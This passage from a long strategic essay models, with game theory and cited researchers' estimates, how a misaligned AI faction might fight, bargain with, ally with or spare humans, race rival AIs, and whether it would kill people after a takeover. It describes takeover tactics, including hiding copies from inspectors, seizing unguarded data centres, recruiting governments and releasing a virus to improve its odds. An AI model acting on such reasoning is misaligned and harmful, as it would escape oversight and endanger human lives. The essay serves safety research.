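Suppose war costs each side 10% of the value of the disputed resources. The faction holds 10% of those resources, and its chance of winning is 50% plus 0.4 times its share, or 54%. If people gave it half of the resources, its chance would rise to 70%. War would then be worth 60% of the total value to it, so it would take the half and attack anyway. It would need about two-thirds to prefer peace. That would leave people with a third, but they can expect 36% by fighting immediately, so they fight.

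People might avoid this problem by handing over resources in small amounts. This can work if both sides keep short truces and the faction's power grows smoothly with its resources. It can fail if one transfer suddenly makes the faction much stronger, for example by giving it enough computers to train a far more capable successor.

Giving the faction something it couldn't easily turn into power might work better. If it wanted theorems proved, people could give it the proofs instead of the computers needed to find them. It would still want some protection from shutdown, which would be harder to provide without making it stronger.

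### Limits on the fighting

Even if the sides cannot agree on peace, they might agree to restrain themselves. In a limited war, both sides hold back some weapons, targets or aims. Goldstein represents the choice between total and limited war with these payoffs, where the first number in each cell is the faction's and the second is people's:

| | People fight a total war | People fight a limited war |
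|---|---|---|
| Faction fights a total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| Faction fights a limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Both sides do best if both show restraint, but a side that shows restraint alone gets nothing. Let x be the probability that the other side will hold back. Restraint is worth 0.4x and total war is worth 0.3x + 0.1(1 − x), so restraint pays only if:

0.4x ≥ 0.1 + 0.2x, or x ≥ 0.5

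Each side therefore holds back only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. The threshold depends heavily on how much a side can gain by surprising an opponent that is holding back. If that gain were 0.38 instead of 0.3, the required probability would be 83%. If it were more than 0.4, holding back would never be the better choice, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, as in Salib and Goldstein's model.

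To reach even 50% confidence, the sides need to expect the same limits. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can often do this without talking, by choosing a focal point, a solution that stands out to both sides. If two people win a prize by naming the same positive number, they tend to choose 1. Schelling thought limits in war work in much the same way. An island's coastline makes a good boundary because everybody can see where the land ends, whereas a line across the middle of the island would be one of many possible lines. A ban on all nuclear weapons is similarly easy to recognise. In the Korean War, China and the United States fought each other, but neither tried to conquer the other's territory.

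Schelling also asked whether both sides could cross a given limit. A country that bombs an enemy's cities can expect the enemy to bomb its own. Goldstein doubts that an AI faction would have anything equivalent to lose. It might have no cities, and if all of its AIs could fight, it would have no civilians for people to spare in return for the AIs sparing human civilians. Biological weapons could kill people without harming the AIs. The faction's computers might also be in a human city, so people could not bomb them without killing their own civilians. Even tit for tat, in which each side copies the other's last move, requires a way to decide which moves are equivalent.

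Agreeing on a boundary would be a serious problem for a faction that runs on thousands of rented computers, but a smaller one for a faction in a single data centre, whose walls are an obvious limit. The sides could also exchange different kinds of restraint. For example, the faction might leave hospitals and water systems alone as long as people did not cut its electricity. An AI trained on human writing would know which limits people usually recognise, although it might not expect people to respect them in a war against an AI. Limits on copying would be harder to agree on, because a copy can cross a national border unnoticed and no particular number of copies is an obvious place to stop.

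People could also create focal points in advance. Goldstein mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of publishing a price list for military actions, which could match each human city with a group of computers. Goldstein also suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. A price list would be easy to publish, but the faction would learn from it which computers people might attack.

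### Trade and legal rights

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts and own property. People and AIs could then trade repeatedly, and each side would lose future gains by attacking the other. Suppose trade is worth 3 a year to an AI with a yearly discount factor of 0.9, so all its future trade is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. If the AI could gain 20 by robbing its trading partner, but nobody would ever trade with it again, it would do better to keep trading.

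The proposal is more promising before an initial attack than after one, because a government could hardly recognise the faction's right to a building it had just stolen. The government might let the faction return the building and rent computers instead, but the faction would have to trust people not to switch it off as soon as it left. Legal rights might help, because a court could enforce the agreement against a government that changed its mind, but the government could also change the law, and the faction would probably know that.

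Trade also protects people only while they have something to sell. Suppose the AI learned to do most of their work itself, and trade was worth only 1 a year to it. Its future trade would then be worth 10, less than the 20 it could gain from robbery. Salib and Goldstein exclude the most capable AIs from their argument because those AIs might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them.

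### Promises from a side that is growing stronger

A rising power might avoid a preventive war if it could make a credible promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could reassure its rivals if it seemed likely to gain an overwhelming advantage from powerful AI. The United States in that paper is in the same position as the AI in the two-round example, so most of the paper's ideas are also relevant to an AI faction.

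Patell and Guest argue that making a sacrifice now, such as handing back half the computers in the data centre, is poor evidence of restraint. A state that plans to dominate its rivals later has even more to gain from avoiding being attacked today than a peaceful state does, so it will make the same sacrifice. The sacrifice is also already made by the time the state has to keep its promise, so it doesn't affect what the state does then.

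A penalty for breaking the promise is better, if it is large enough. In the two-round example, the AI could promise to take only 0.5 in the second round, when war would be worth 0.81 to it. Any penalty of at least 0.31 would make it keep the promise, and both sides would do better than in a war. Losing its reputation probably wouldn't be a large enough penalty, because an AI with a 90% chance of winning a war might no longer care much what people thought of it.

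Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could put valuable assets in escrow with a third party, which would take them away if the United States broke its promise. For example, it could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. A faction could accept a similar arrangement quite easily, since it doesn't need to be near its computers. But it would have to trust the host country not to switch them off for some other reason. The computers would also have to remain worth at least 0.31 to the AI after it had grown stronger, which is unlikely if it could by then build far more of its own.

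A stronger kind of promise would make an attack impossible. Patell and Guest discuss weapons that can fire only in response to an attack and systems that disable important assets if their owner strikes first. They also consider AIs that lack dangerous abilities or refuse to use them. A rival would have to verify these AIs' limits and confirm that there were no secret AIs without them. Any successor that the AIs helped build would need the same limits.

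These problems look even worse for a faction. Even if it let inspectors study every machine in its data centre, they could not rule out a hidden copy elsewhere. If it agreed to report all its copies to an outside monitor, people would still have to trust it about any they could not find.

A promise can also lose credibility if whoever makes it might change. Patell and Guest point out that a state's leaders can be replaced, or may become more aggressive as they gain power. People's promises to a faction would have this problem, because voters could elect a government that wanted revenge. An AI that nobody retrained might have more stable goals than a government does, but this would not reassure people much unless they knew what those goals were.

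Patell and Guest think the United States might not need to offer its rivals complete certainty. If they doubted that it would gain an overwhelming advantage, or that it would misuse one, even a modest reassurance could prevent a war. People would have less doubt about a faction that had already attacked them. But a temporary promise could still be useful, because it might hold long enough for people to strengthen their defences. The faction would want similar protection if it expected people to use the time that way.

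### Peace on worse terms than before AI

A deal can be better than war for both sides and still be bad for people. Mohseni points out that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if talks failed. Before AI existed, people had all the resources to themselves. A powerful AI that could take much of what they have if talks failed would make them willing to accept less.

In his model, people get a share x of all resources, and their payoff is:

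u(x) = 1 − e^(−sx)

Here s is how productive the resources are in people's hands. Before AI, s was 1, so people had a payoff of 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. Suppose that AI has raised s to 5, but that people would lose half of their original payoff if talks failed. They would need 20% of all resources to be as well off as before. If the AI had nearly all the bargaining power and needed little from people, it could offer them about 7.6%, which would give them a payoff of 0.32, half of what they had before AI. They would accept, because refusing would leave them no better off, and the fighting would end.

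People could get a better deal from an AI that doesn't care about them if it depends on what they provide, such as labour, chips and electricity, or if they could do it serious damage when talks fail. In Mohseni's model, these two kinds of leverage together must be worth more to the AI than the share people need. In the example, an AI that could produce 70% as much without people depends on them for 30% of its output, so it could still gain by leaving them the 20% they need. If it could produce 90% as much without them, people would also have to be able to destroy more than 10% of what it could produce. Both kinds of leverage are likely to shrink as the AI becomes more capable, so Mohseni recommends setting up ways to bind an AI to future terms while people can still stop it from becoming independent.

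Even given these results, people might not end up worse off. If the AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything from them, they would lose nothing when talks failed. An AI whose demand for resources kept growing would have to care much more about people to leave them a reasonable share than an AI with a satiable goal would. The outcome would also depend on whether people bargained with one AI or several competing ones. Competing AIs might offer people more, but no more than the value of what people could still contribute.

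### When one side is much stronger

People who can easily shut a faction down have little reason to offer it anything. If the AI is far stronger instead, deals are still possible, but they all give the AI almost everything. Suppose it has a 99% chance of winning, and fighting would use up resources worth only 0.1% of the prize. It would then insist on at least 98.9%, leaving people no more than 1.1%. The AI would gain nothing by making peace if people kept the whole 1.1%, and only 0.1% of the prize if they kept 1%. A short delay for negotiations, or a small risk that people would break the agreement and attack, could outweigh that gain.

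## How rival AI factions change the choice

An AI faction with no rivals can wait to attack people until its chances are best. If other factions are growing too, one of them may act first.

James Miller's January 2024 essay, *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, centres on rivalry between AIs. Miller compares misaligned AIs to the Spanish conqueror Hernán Cortés, who had Spanish rivals as well as Aztec enemies. He argues that an AI that expects others to overtake it may seize an easy target, such as a data centre, before it is confident of winning a war, and may look for human allies to make up for its weakness.

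Miller acknowledges that the comparison assumes that attempts to align AIs fail and that several competing AIs with different interests emerge. It also assumes that some of these AIs foresee that they will fall behind, and that none can improve fast enough to quickly gain an overwhelming advantage.

### Attacking before a rival does

Suppose that a faction has a 30% chance of winning if it attacks now and a 60% chance if it attacks in a year. If a rival moves first, the faction has no chance at all. Let r be the probability that a rival does so within the year:

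Attacking now: 0.3  
Waiting: 0.6 × (1 − r)

The two are equal when r is 0.5, so attacking now is better if a rival is more than 50% likely to move. In general, the threshold is 1 minus the chance of winning now divided by the chance of winning later. It depends on how fast the faction's chances are improving, not on how good they are:

| Chance of winning now | Chance of winning in a year | Attack now if the chance of a rival moving exceeds |
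|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 67% |
| 30% | 60% | 50% |
| 30% | 33% | 9% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 9% |

A faction with almost no chance of success can therefore be in as much of a hurry to attack as a much stronger one. This could lead to a series of mostly failed attacks, as each AI that has stopped improving acts before a better one arrives.

The table assumes that the faction will attack sooner or later. A weak faction might do better by never attacking, but rivals make that option less attractive too. Suppose a faction could live at peace with people on terms worth 0.7 of everything in dispute. Without rivals, it would choose peace. But if a rival's victory would end that peace, the faction should attack now once r exceeds 57%.

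Several rivals can be dangerous even if each is unlikely to attack. If each independently has a 10% chance of attacking during the year, seven are enough to raise r above 50%.

But the faction could still win after a rival's attack. If the attack failed and people then improved security everywhere, the faction might have a 20% chance of winning, which would raise the threshold from 50% to 75%. If the attack weakened people enough to give the faction at least a 30% chance, the faction would never have a reason to attack first.

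The rival is presumably making the same calculation. Two equal factions cannot each have a 60% chance of winning everything next year, so suppose each has 40%. Each would rather wait if it were sure the other would wait, but would attack now if there were a 25% chance that the other would attack. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes this fear of being attacked from greed, which tempts an agent to betray even a partner that is certain to cooperate. If attacking now gave a faction a 50% chance of winning, it would have both motives, and its rival could not prevent an attack by promising to wait.

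### Taking resources before a rival does

Rivals can also give a faction a reason to keep expanding after an initial attack. Suppose two factions hold ten data centres each, and each one's chance of defeating the other equals its share of the data centres they hold between them. Five more data centres are poorly guarded. Whichever faction takes them will have 15 out of 25 and a 60% chance of winning, while the other's chance falls to 40%. Each faction has a reason to take them even if its final goal needs only one data centre. So a goal that limited resources can satisfy is less of a safeguard when there are rivals.

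In some experiments, AI systems have taken too much from a shared resource. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 test called GovSim, in which groups of language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even with the most advanced of the 15 models, the resource survived only 54% of the time. The models were much weaker than today's and were not at war with one another, so the result is only weak evidence of how hostile factions would behave.

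A faction is most likely to hurry if easy targets remain, capturing them would make it stronger, and a rival could capture them soon. The initial attack may increase the pressure to hurry by showing every other faction how easy it is to seize a data centre. People can reduce this pressure by guarding the remaining data centres, since a faction doesn't need to race for a target its rivals can't take.

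### Enemies on two sides

Rivals can also make expansion too dangerous. Suppose a faction has an 80% chance of winning its next fight with people, but winning would leave it so weak that a rival would have a 50% chance of destroying it. Its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. If its current position is worth half as much to it as success, and defeat is worth nothing, it stops. Without the rival, its chance of success would be 80%, so it would keep expanding.

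A rival gives an AI faction reason not to expand only if fighting people would weaken the faction. If it could capture a working chip factory with few losses, victory might leave it better able to defeat its rival. The faction's present position must also be fairly safe, because a faction that expects a rival to attack whether or not it expands has less reason to hold back.

People and other AI systems might also form a coalition against the faction closest to winning. Suppose four AI factions have 40%, 25%, 20% and 15% of their combined strength. None of the weaker three can stop the leader alone, but together they have 60%, and people's help would make them stronger still. Even if none of them cares about people, they have a reason to cooperate, because the leader's victory would end their chances of winning. If the leader expects this, it may stop expanding before it alarms them.

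Such a coalition can succeed only if its members notice the danger in time, can fight together, and are collectively at least as strong as the leader. Each member would also prefer that the others do most of the fighting. The faction with 25% has another reason to hold back, because it will probably be the next target if the leader falls. Coalitions of weaker states could often defeat the most powerful one, but they seldom try. Divisions among attackers also don't always save their victims. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) lists disunity among the handicaps the conquistadors overcame.

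The initial attack could instead unite AI systems against people. If people respond by shutting down every AI that resembles the attacker, even AIs that took no part in the attack would have a reason to join the attacker. People are more likely to find AI allies if they can tell the attacker apart from other AIs and convince those AIs that they will be safe. People would still have to be careful, because a misaligned AI might help them just to get rid of a competitor.

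Saklakov conjectures that a lasting peace probably requires every advanced AI to be worse off if it attacks, because a single attacker could draw all the others into a conflict. He doesn't prove this, and it seems too pessimistic if the others can defeat the attacker quickly. If one AI is willing to attack, some fighting is likely, but how far it spreads depends on what the others stand to gain or lose.

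### Human allies

A faction short of robots may need people to guard its buildings, repair its machines and keep its electricity on. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) describes a scenario in which the American president orders a developer to shut down its misaligned AI, Agent-4, but copies survive, hidden on computers around the world. Agent-4 then spreads more copies online and offers to help the leaders of several dozen countries catch up with the United States. It tells them they should trust the United States even less than they trust Agent-4. In return, it hopes to gain computers, access to infrastructure and political influence.

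The need to keep such allies could restrain a faction. It could not easily attack the countries that host its computers, and Miller suggests that it might keep its promises in order to protect its reputation. As with trade, this restraint lasts only while future deals are worth more to the faction than betrayal. Human allies are therefore in most danger when the faction is about to defeat its last rival and will soon no longer need anyone's trust.

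A faction that could start again under another name would have less to lose by breaking an agreement. Hammond and colleagues suggest giving AI agents unique identifiers so they can build reputations, but a faction in hiding would probably avoid one. Alliances can also spread the fighting, because allies may expect help against their own enemies.

Even a faction that keeps its promises may not offer its allies much. In Mohseni's model, if an AI has strong bargaining power, people can end up worse off than before AI, even if the AI depends on them completely. A faction that could choose among dozens of countries eager to ally with it would probably have that power, since each country would have to offer more than the others.

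### Commitments and threats between AI systems

AI factions could try to divide resources rather than fight over them. But their bargaining could fail, as it can between people, when neither side knows how strong the other is. Hammond and colleagues point out that such failures come from the parties' incentives rather than a lack of ability, so making AIs more capable may not prevent them.

AIs might, however, be able to bind themselves in ways that people can't, for example by retraining themselves or handing a decision to a successor with fixed goals. A 2026 forum post, *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, describes how two AIs, A and B, might use this ability:

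1. Before they bargain, each can commit itself to limits on the procedure it will use, such as never accepting less than half. It can also choose whether to find out what the other has committed to.
2. Bargaining begins once each knows the other's complete procedure.
3. If their demands are compatible, they divide the resource. If A insists on 50% and B on 70%, each does what it had decided to do if they disagreed, which could mean going to war.

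Faction A's procedure can depend on faction B's. For example, A might demand everything if it can prove that B's procedure would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. A might also avoid learning about B's early commitments, so that B has nothing to gain by making an aggressive one. This is risky, because B might be doing the same.

The post assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither AI has private information, which rules out many of the usual causes of war. But the two AIs can still fight, because each may commit before it knows what the other has done. Suppose B would accept a demand for half, and war is worth 0.3 to A. If A commits to demanding 70%, B gives in if it is still uncommitted and fights if it has already committed to half. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B is uncommitted, the higher demand is worth 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.54. That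 is more than the 0.5 A would be sure to get by demanding half, so A accepts a 40% risk of war.

Each AI therefore has a reason to commit first. Hammond and colleagues warn that this could lead to a "commitment race", in which AIs rush into incompatible or mistaken commitments.

A commenter on the post suggests a way to make such clashes less destructive. Each AI would claim 51% of the resource and commit to destroying anything the other held above 49%. It would also commit to destroying a further half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own share fell below 51%. If they began with equal shares, each would end up with 47%. The remaining 6% would be destroyed, which could be much less than the losses from a war.

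An AI that can make binding promises can usually make binding threats too. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and which is more effective if the hacker can guarantee to restore them. A faction that had seized a power station could likewise promise to leave it undamaged in exchange for another data centre.

Some commitments could also make it impossible for a faction to stop. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that it could launch its nuclear weapons even if an attack incapacitated its leaders. An AI that had bound itself to retaliate automatically might keep fighting after it no longer had any reason to. If its rivals had made similar commitments, a small attack could start a much larger war.

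### Whether AI systems would cooperate instead

AI systems might be much better than people at avoiding such conflicts. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares two AIs to companies that can either trade or merge. Trading involves the costs of bargaining, enforcing contracts and missing good deals because each side keeps secrets. Merging avoids some of these costs, and Dai thinks it might be much more attractive to AIs than to companies, because they could create a third AI to pursue both their goals. Its utility function might be:

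U = w × U₁ + (1 − w) × U₂

Here U₁ and U₂ are the original AIs' utility functions, and w is the weight they agree to give U₁. If both functions have diminishing returns, the new AI will usually divide its resources between the two goals. If both are linear, it will usually get the highest total by giving everything to one goal, so the AIs would have to build the agreed division into its goal in some other way.

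AIs might also inspect each other's code to check that a promise was genuine. Hammond and colleagues report that theoretical work supports this idea but had found no practical use by 2025. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, a 2023 forum post, gives reasons to doubt that it will be easy. An AI may have no explicit utility function to merge with another AI's, and reading its code might reveal as little about its intentions as an MRI scan reveals about a person's. Inspection would also miss any hidden copies of an AI.

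These are good reasons to doubt that the first dangerous AIs will be able to merge, but those reasons are weaker for AIs with a common origin. Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems built from the same base model may more easily reason about each other. The AI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026 cooperated on a large scale, but they all belonged to OpenAI.

AIs might also find a way to cooperate without fully understanding each other. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 and a misaligned Chinese AI combine hundreds of thousands of copies of themselves into one interdependent group, spread throughout a Chinese company's systems, so that neither will betray the other. This arrangement might last only until one of them learned to manage without the other.

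If rival factions merged, they would no longer need to race each other for resources, but they would also no longer hold each other back. People would face a single, stronger faction and could not play one AI off against another.

People could also lose legal protection. The economist Robin Hanson argues that people could have a long and prosperous future among far more capable robots if the same laws that kept the peace among robots also kept the peace between robots and people. The forum post *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* replies that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. Even AIs that did not merge might deny people legal protection, because rivals can cooperate against an outsider. In 1900, for example, eight foreign powers, several of them rivals, sent a joint force to put down the Boxer uprising in China.

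The draft paper *The Polarity Problem* argues that people would nevertheless tend to be safer with many powerful AIs than with one. In its example, each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If one AI defeats all the others, there is only a 10% chance that it shares those values. If 20 AIs share power, the chance that at least one does is 88%, provided that their values are independent. But AIs trained in similar ways could easily share the same faults, and one friendly AI among 20 might have too little power to protect anybody. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith stresses that many AIs could compete and cooperate with each other while leaving people out altogether.

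The friendly AI might also be unable to join the others. *Strategic implications* points out that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it could not easily merge with one that doesn't, because the merged AI could not both allow this and refuse it. If merging made AIs much stronger, the systems that people controlled best would be at a disadvantage.

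## Whether a winning AI would leave people a share

An AI faction has little reason to stop expanding once it has beaten or absorbed its rivals and people can no longer threaten it. But it could expand without killing everyone. It might fill most of the solar system with machines and leave people the small part they need, or it might take that part too.

### The price of a little sunlight

Some people hope that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, replies with a calculation. Suppose the AI builds a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the whole Sun. To keep the Earth lit, it would have to leave a hole. The Earth has a radius r of about 6.4 million metres and is a distance d of about 150 billion metres from the Sun, so the hole would let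 through this share of the Sun's light:

πr² / 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is a little less than half a billionth. The same share of businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault would hardly notice losing $77, but that is no reason to expect him to send it to a stranger. Similarly, the hole would leave the AI with slightly less energy for everything it wants, and the AI would get nothing in return if it cares about nothing on Earth.

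Yudkowsky accepts that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted one, but argues that the decision depends almost entirely on what Arnault wants rather than on how rich he is. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people use about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An AI that cared about people could therefore keep them alive even in a much smaller solar system.

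This is a good reply to people who rely only on the size of the solar system. But the reply assumes that the AI always has a use for more energy, which is true if its goal is insatiable but not for every goal.

### Paying for the sunlight

People might try to buy their sunlight from the AI. The law of comparative advantage, which economists credit to David Ricardo, shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania takes 10 hours to make either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia trades 30 extra buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

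But the law of comparative advantage shows only that trading is better than not trading, not that it is better than conquest. Freedonia saves one hour by trading. If it could save two hours by seizing and farming Sylvania's land, it would be better off without the Sylvanians. Yudkowsky notes that Europeans could not always make more money by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land. Horses could still work after the car was invented, but their work was not always worth the cost of feeding them.

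People could keep their sunlight through trade only if they used it to make something worth more to the AI than anything the AI could make with it. They might manage this while the AI still needed human workers, but they could expect to get less as it came to depend on them less, as in Mohseni's bargaining model.

In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Guive Assadi gives a different selfish reason for sparing people. He argues that AIs with property rights would not kill or rob people, because doing so would undermine a property system extremely valuable to the AIs. An AI that watched others rob people might fear that it would be next. The argument seems most persuasive if there are many AIs and each expects newer ones to overtake it. A single AI that had already defeated everyone would have much less use for property law.

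### The argument from slight concern

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks that arguments about indifferent AIs leave out the most important question, which is whether an AI would be completely indifferent. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guesses that killing people would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. Even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than such a small gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano thinks most societies would pay much more than that for many minor goals, including respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

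Sunlight is only a small part of what he thinks an AI would give up to spare people. He thinks it would be more likely to kill them by wrecking the climate as it rapidly built up its industry. To keep the Earth habitable, it would have to slow down, and he guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. Ryan Greenblatt reaches a similar conclusion in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He expects that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and that it would give up well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. A delay permanently reduces those resources because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach.

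In the LessWrong discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt describes how a patient AI might keep the delay short. It could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then continue. After a few decades it could give people an entire star while giving up almost nothing more. Leaving the Earth intact and building more in space would take longer, but he thinks the delay would probably still be less than a year.

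An AI that cared only very slightly might therefore choose the shelters and let the oceans boil. It might also scan people's brains and run them as computer programs, which Greenblatt calls uploads. In either case, people could survive but lose almost everything they had.

### Where the concern might come from

Training might give an AI some concern for people. Christiano expects the process that forms an AI's preferences to be messy, and he sees many ways an AI could come to care a little about the civilisation that created it. Greenblatt points out that humans give some weight to what other intelligent beings want, even though a mind could care about a vast number of other things. A commenter replies that humans are a single example, and that minds formed in other circumstances will probably want other things. The reply is fair, but one example is still some evidence that such concern can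 arise without anyone designing it.

An AI that did not care about people might also spare them because someone else cared. It could expect to meet aliens who would reward it for keeping its creators alive. Greenblatt also considers acausal trade, in which two agents who can never communicate each do something for the other because each predicts that the other will do the same. In a version Christiano describes, a surviving civilisation elsewhere creates simulated AIs that wrongly believe they have won a war, and rewards the ones that behave kindly. If an AI thought it had a one-in-a-million chance of being in such a simulation, it would spare people for a reward worth more than a thousandth of everything it hoped to gain, because the expected reward would be more than a billionth of that total.

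Greenblatt later put the chance at about 35% that an AI would, for its own reasons, care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive. He put the chance that trade would give it sufficient reason to do so at about 75%, assuming that the AI cared about such trades and nobody offered more for a different outcome.

Those conditions are hard to meet. One commenter suggests that many buyers would prefer a frozen copy of humanity, perhaps out of curiosity. Another doubts that aliens would mind losing these particular people if they could have a trillion happy beings somewhere else. Greenblatt replies that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that people considered as bad as death. Before its industry killed everyone, the AI would also have to work out who might pay. A figure of 75% seems high for a chain of events that nobody can test.

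### Why slight concern might not be enough

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes points out that a billionth of the reachable universe could be an entire galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. He compares the AI to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the money on apples.

Another commenter imagines an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. Killing 8 billion people would be a loss of 8 billion, so the AI would give up the Sun, worth 1,000, to save them. But if saving them required a delay that lost it a galaxy, worth 100 trillion, it would let everyone die. It would accept the delay only if it valued each person more than 12 stars.

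Greenblatt answers that by slight concern he means a willingness to give up perhaps a billionth of one's resources, however large they turn out to be. He thinks people often care in this way, and that even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The answer is consistent, but it requires a particular kind of concern, because an AI that simply added up the value of everything in the universe might care about people and still not give up resources to keep them alive.

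Even the right kind of concern for people might not protect them if the AI is impatient, because it would lose value by any delay. If it discounted the future by only 0.0012% a year, a month's delay would lose it about a millionth of the total value, a thousand times more than an AI willing to give up a billionth would accept. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs are less likely to attempt a takeover and more likely to accept a deal.

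Sparing people could set an AI back much further if it is racing another AI. Suppose two equal AIs are each doubling their industry every month. If one of them pauses for a month to protect people, its share of the total falls from a half to a third, which is a heavy loss. If they can agree to pause together, neither loses ground to the other and both give up very little. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

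The AI might also never get round to leaving people a share. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never pursue extremely small aims well when those aims are unrelated to their main work, even if doing so would take few resources. He thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might do better, and considers such neglect plausible but unlikely.

### Killing people in order to win

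An AI that has already won would give up little by sparing people, but sparing them during the struggle could make it lose. Suppose a very strong AI has a 99.9999% chance of success if it avoids mass killing, and is certain to succeed otherwise. Restraint then loses it, on average, a millionth of the prize. A weaker AI might have a 60% chance of success, which it could raise to 80% by releasing an engineered virus. Restraint would lose this AI a fifth of the prize on average, so if it were willing to give up only a billionth to spare people, it would still release the virus.

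For this reason, Greenblatt expects a takeover by less powerful AIs to kill a larger fraction of people. An AI could still have this reason to kill after a partial victory, since the survivors might fight back or build a rival AI. Failed attempts could also kill a great many people. Having many hostile AIs in different situations makes it more likely that at least one would benefit from a pandemic.

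But mass killing can also make victory less likely, because it could drive away an AI's human allies and provoke a stronger response from everyone else. Greenblatt notes that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless because avoiding bloodshed is often the plotters' best strategy, and he thinks the same would apply to AIs. His critics reply that coup leaders usually need people to rule over, while an AI with enough robots would not. If both points are right, the most dangerous time may be when an AI no longer needs human workers but is not yet strong enough to ignore human enemies.

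### One researcher's estimates

Greenblatt has tried to estimate probabilities from these considerations. His estimates all assume that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power. He counts people as dead if an AI turns them into extremely different people against their will. He counts humanity as extinct if the takeover leads to the death of every human within 300 years.

He begins with industrial growth. He puts the chance that an AI has at least a small motivation to keep people alive at about 85%, and the chance that people die despite such a motivation at about 20%. That gives 0.85 × 0.8, or roughly a 70% chance that people survive industrial growth. He then raises this slightly, because some AIs might care much more and others might not want to expand quickly. This leaves about a 25% chance that most people die from industrial growth, including a 15% chance of extinction.

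He also considers AIs that actively want to kill people or alter them drastically. Training might produce such a wish because people are so prominent in it, but he thinks an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the fate of the people now alive. His figures for the three causes are:

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | about 30% of people die on average, including in extinction |
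| Taking and keeping power | 5% | about 25% of people die on average |
| A wish to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance that many people die, including in extinction |

The figures for taking and keeping power apply only if industrial growth does not cause extinction. Adding the three chances of extinction gives 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. The expected share of people who die is therefore:

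0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

This average combines cases in which everyone dies with cases in which almost everyone lives, so half of humanity is not necessarily the most likely death toll.

Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative, and he has changed his estimates repeatedly, based on further thought and discussion rather than experiments. In comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he first gave a 50% chance that an AI would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover, then lowered it to about 20%. After publishing his notes, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth would kill more than half of humanity to about 35%, but left his estimate for extinction at about 25%.

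### The remaining disagreement

Greenblatt, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that everyone would die if AIs had all the power and no reason of any kind to keep people alive. Greenblatt and Yudkowsky also agree that sparing people would take very little of an AI's resources. They disagree about how likely a misaligned AI is to have a reason to spare people.

Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it reflects and becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. Christiano says he could understand putting the chance of slight concern as low as 50%, but not 10%. A commenter on Redwood Research's version of the notes accepts the outline of Greenblatt's argument but puts the chance at no more than 10–15%. If we replace Greenblatt's 85% with 12% and keep the 20% chance of failure, the chance that slight concern exists and saves people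 from industrial growth falls from about 70% to about 10%.

The disagreement is partly about what the AI would care about. Soares finds it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects it to replace humans with a version it likes better. He compares this to people who preserve nature but might change it profoundly to end wild animals' suffering. Greenblatt thinks an AI could plausibly respect what existing people want for themselves. He asks whether humans would do anything as bad as killing to aliens who wanted to stay on their own planet. One commenter answers that humans might upload the aliens anyway, because the same matter could then support far more minds.

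## What human conquerors did after their first success

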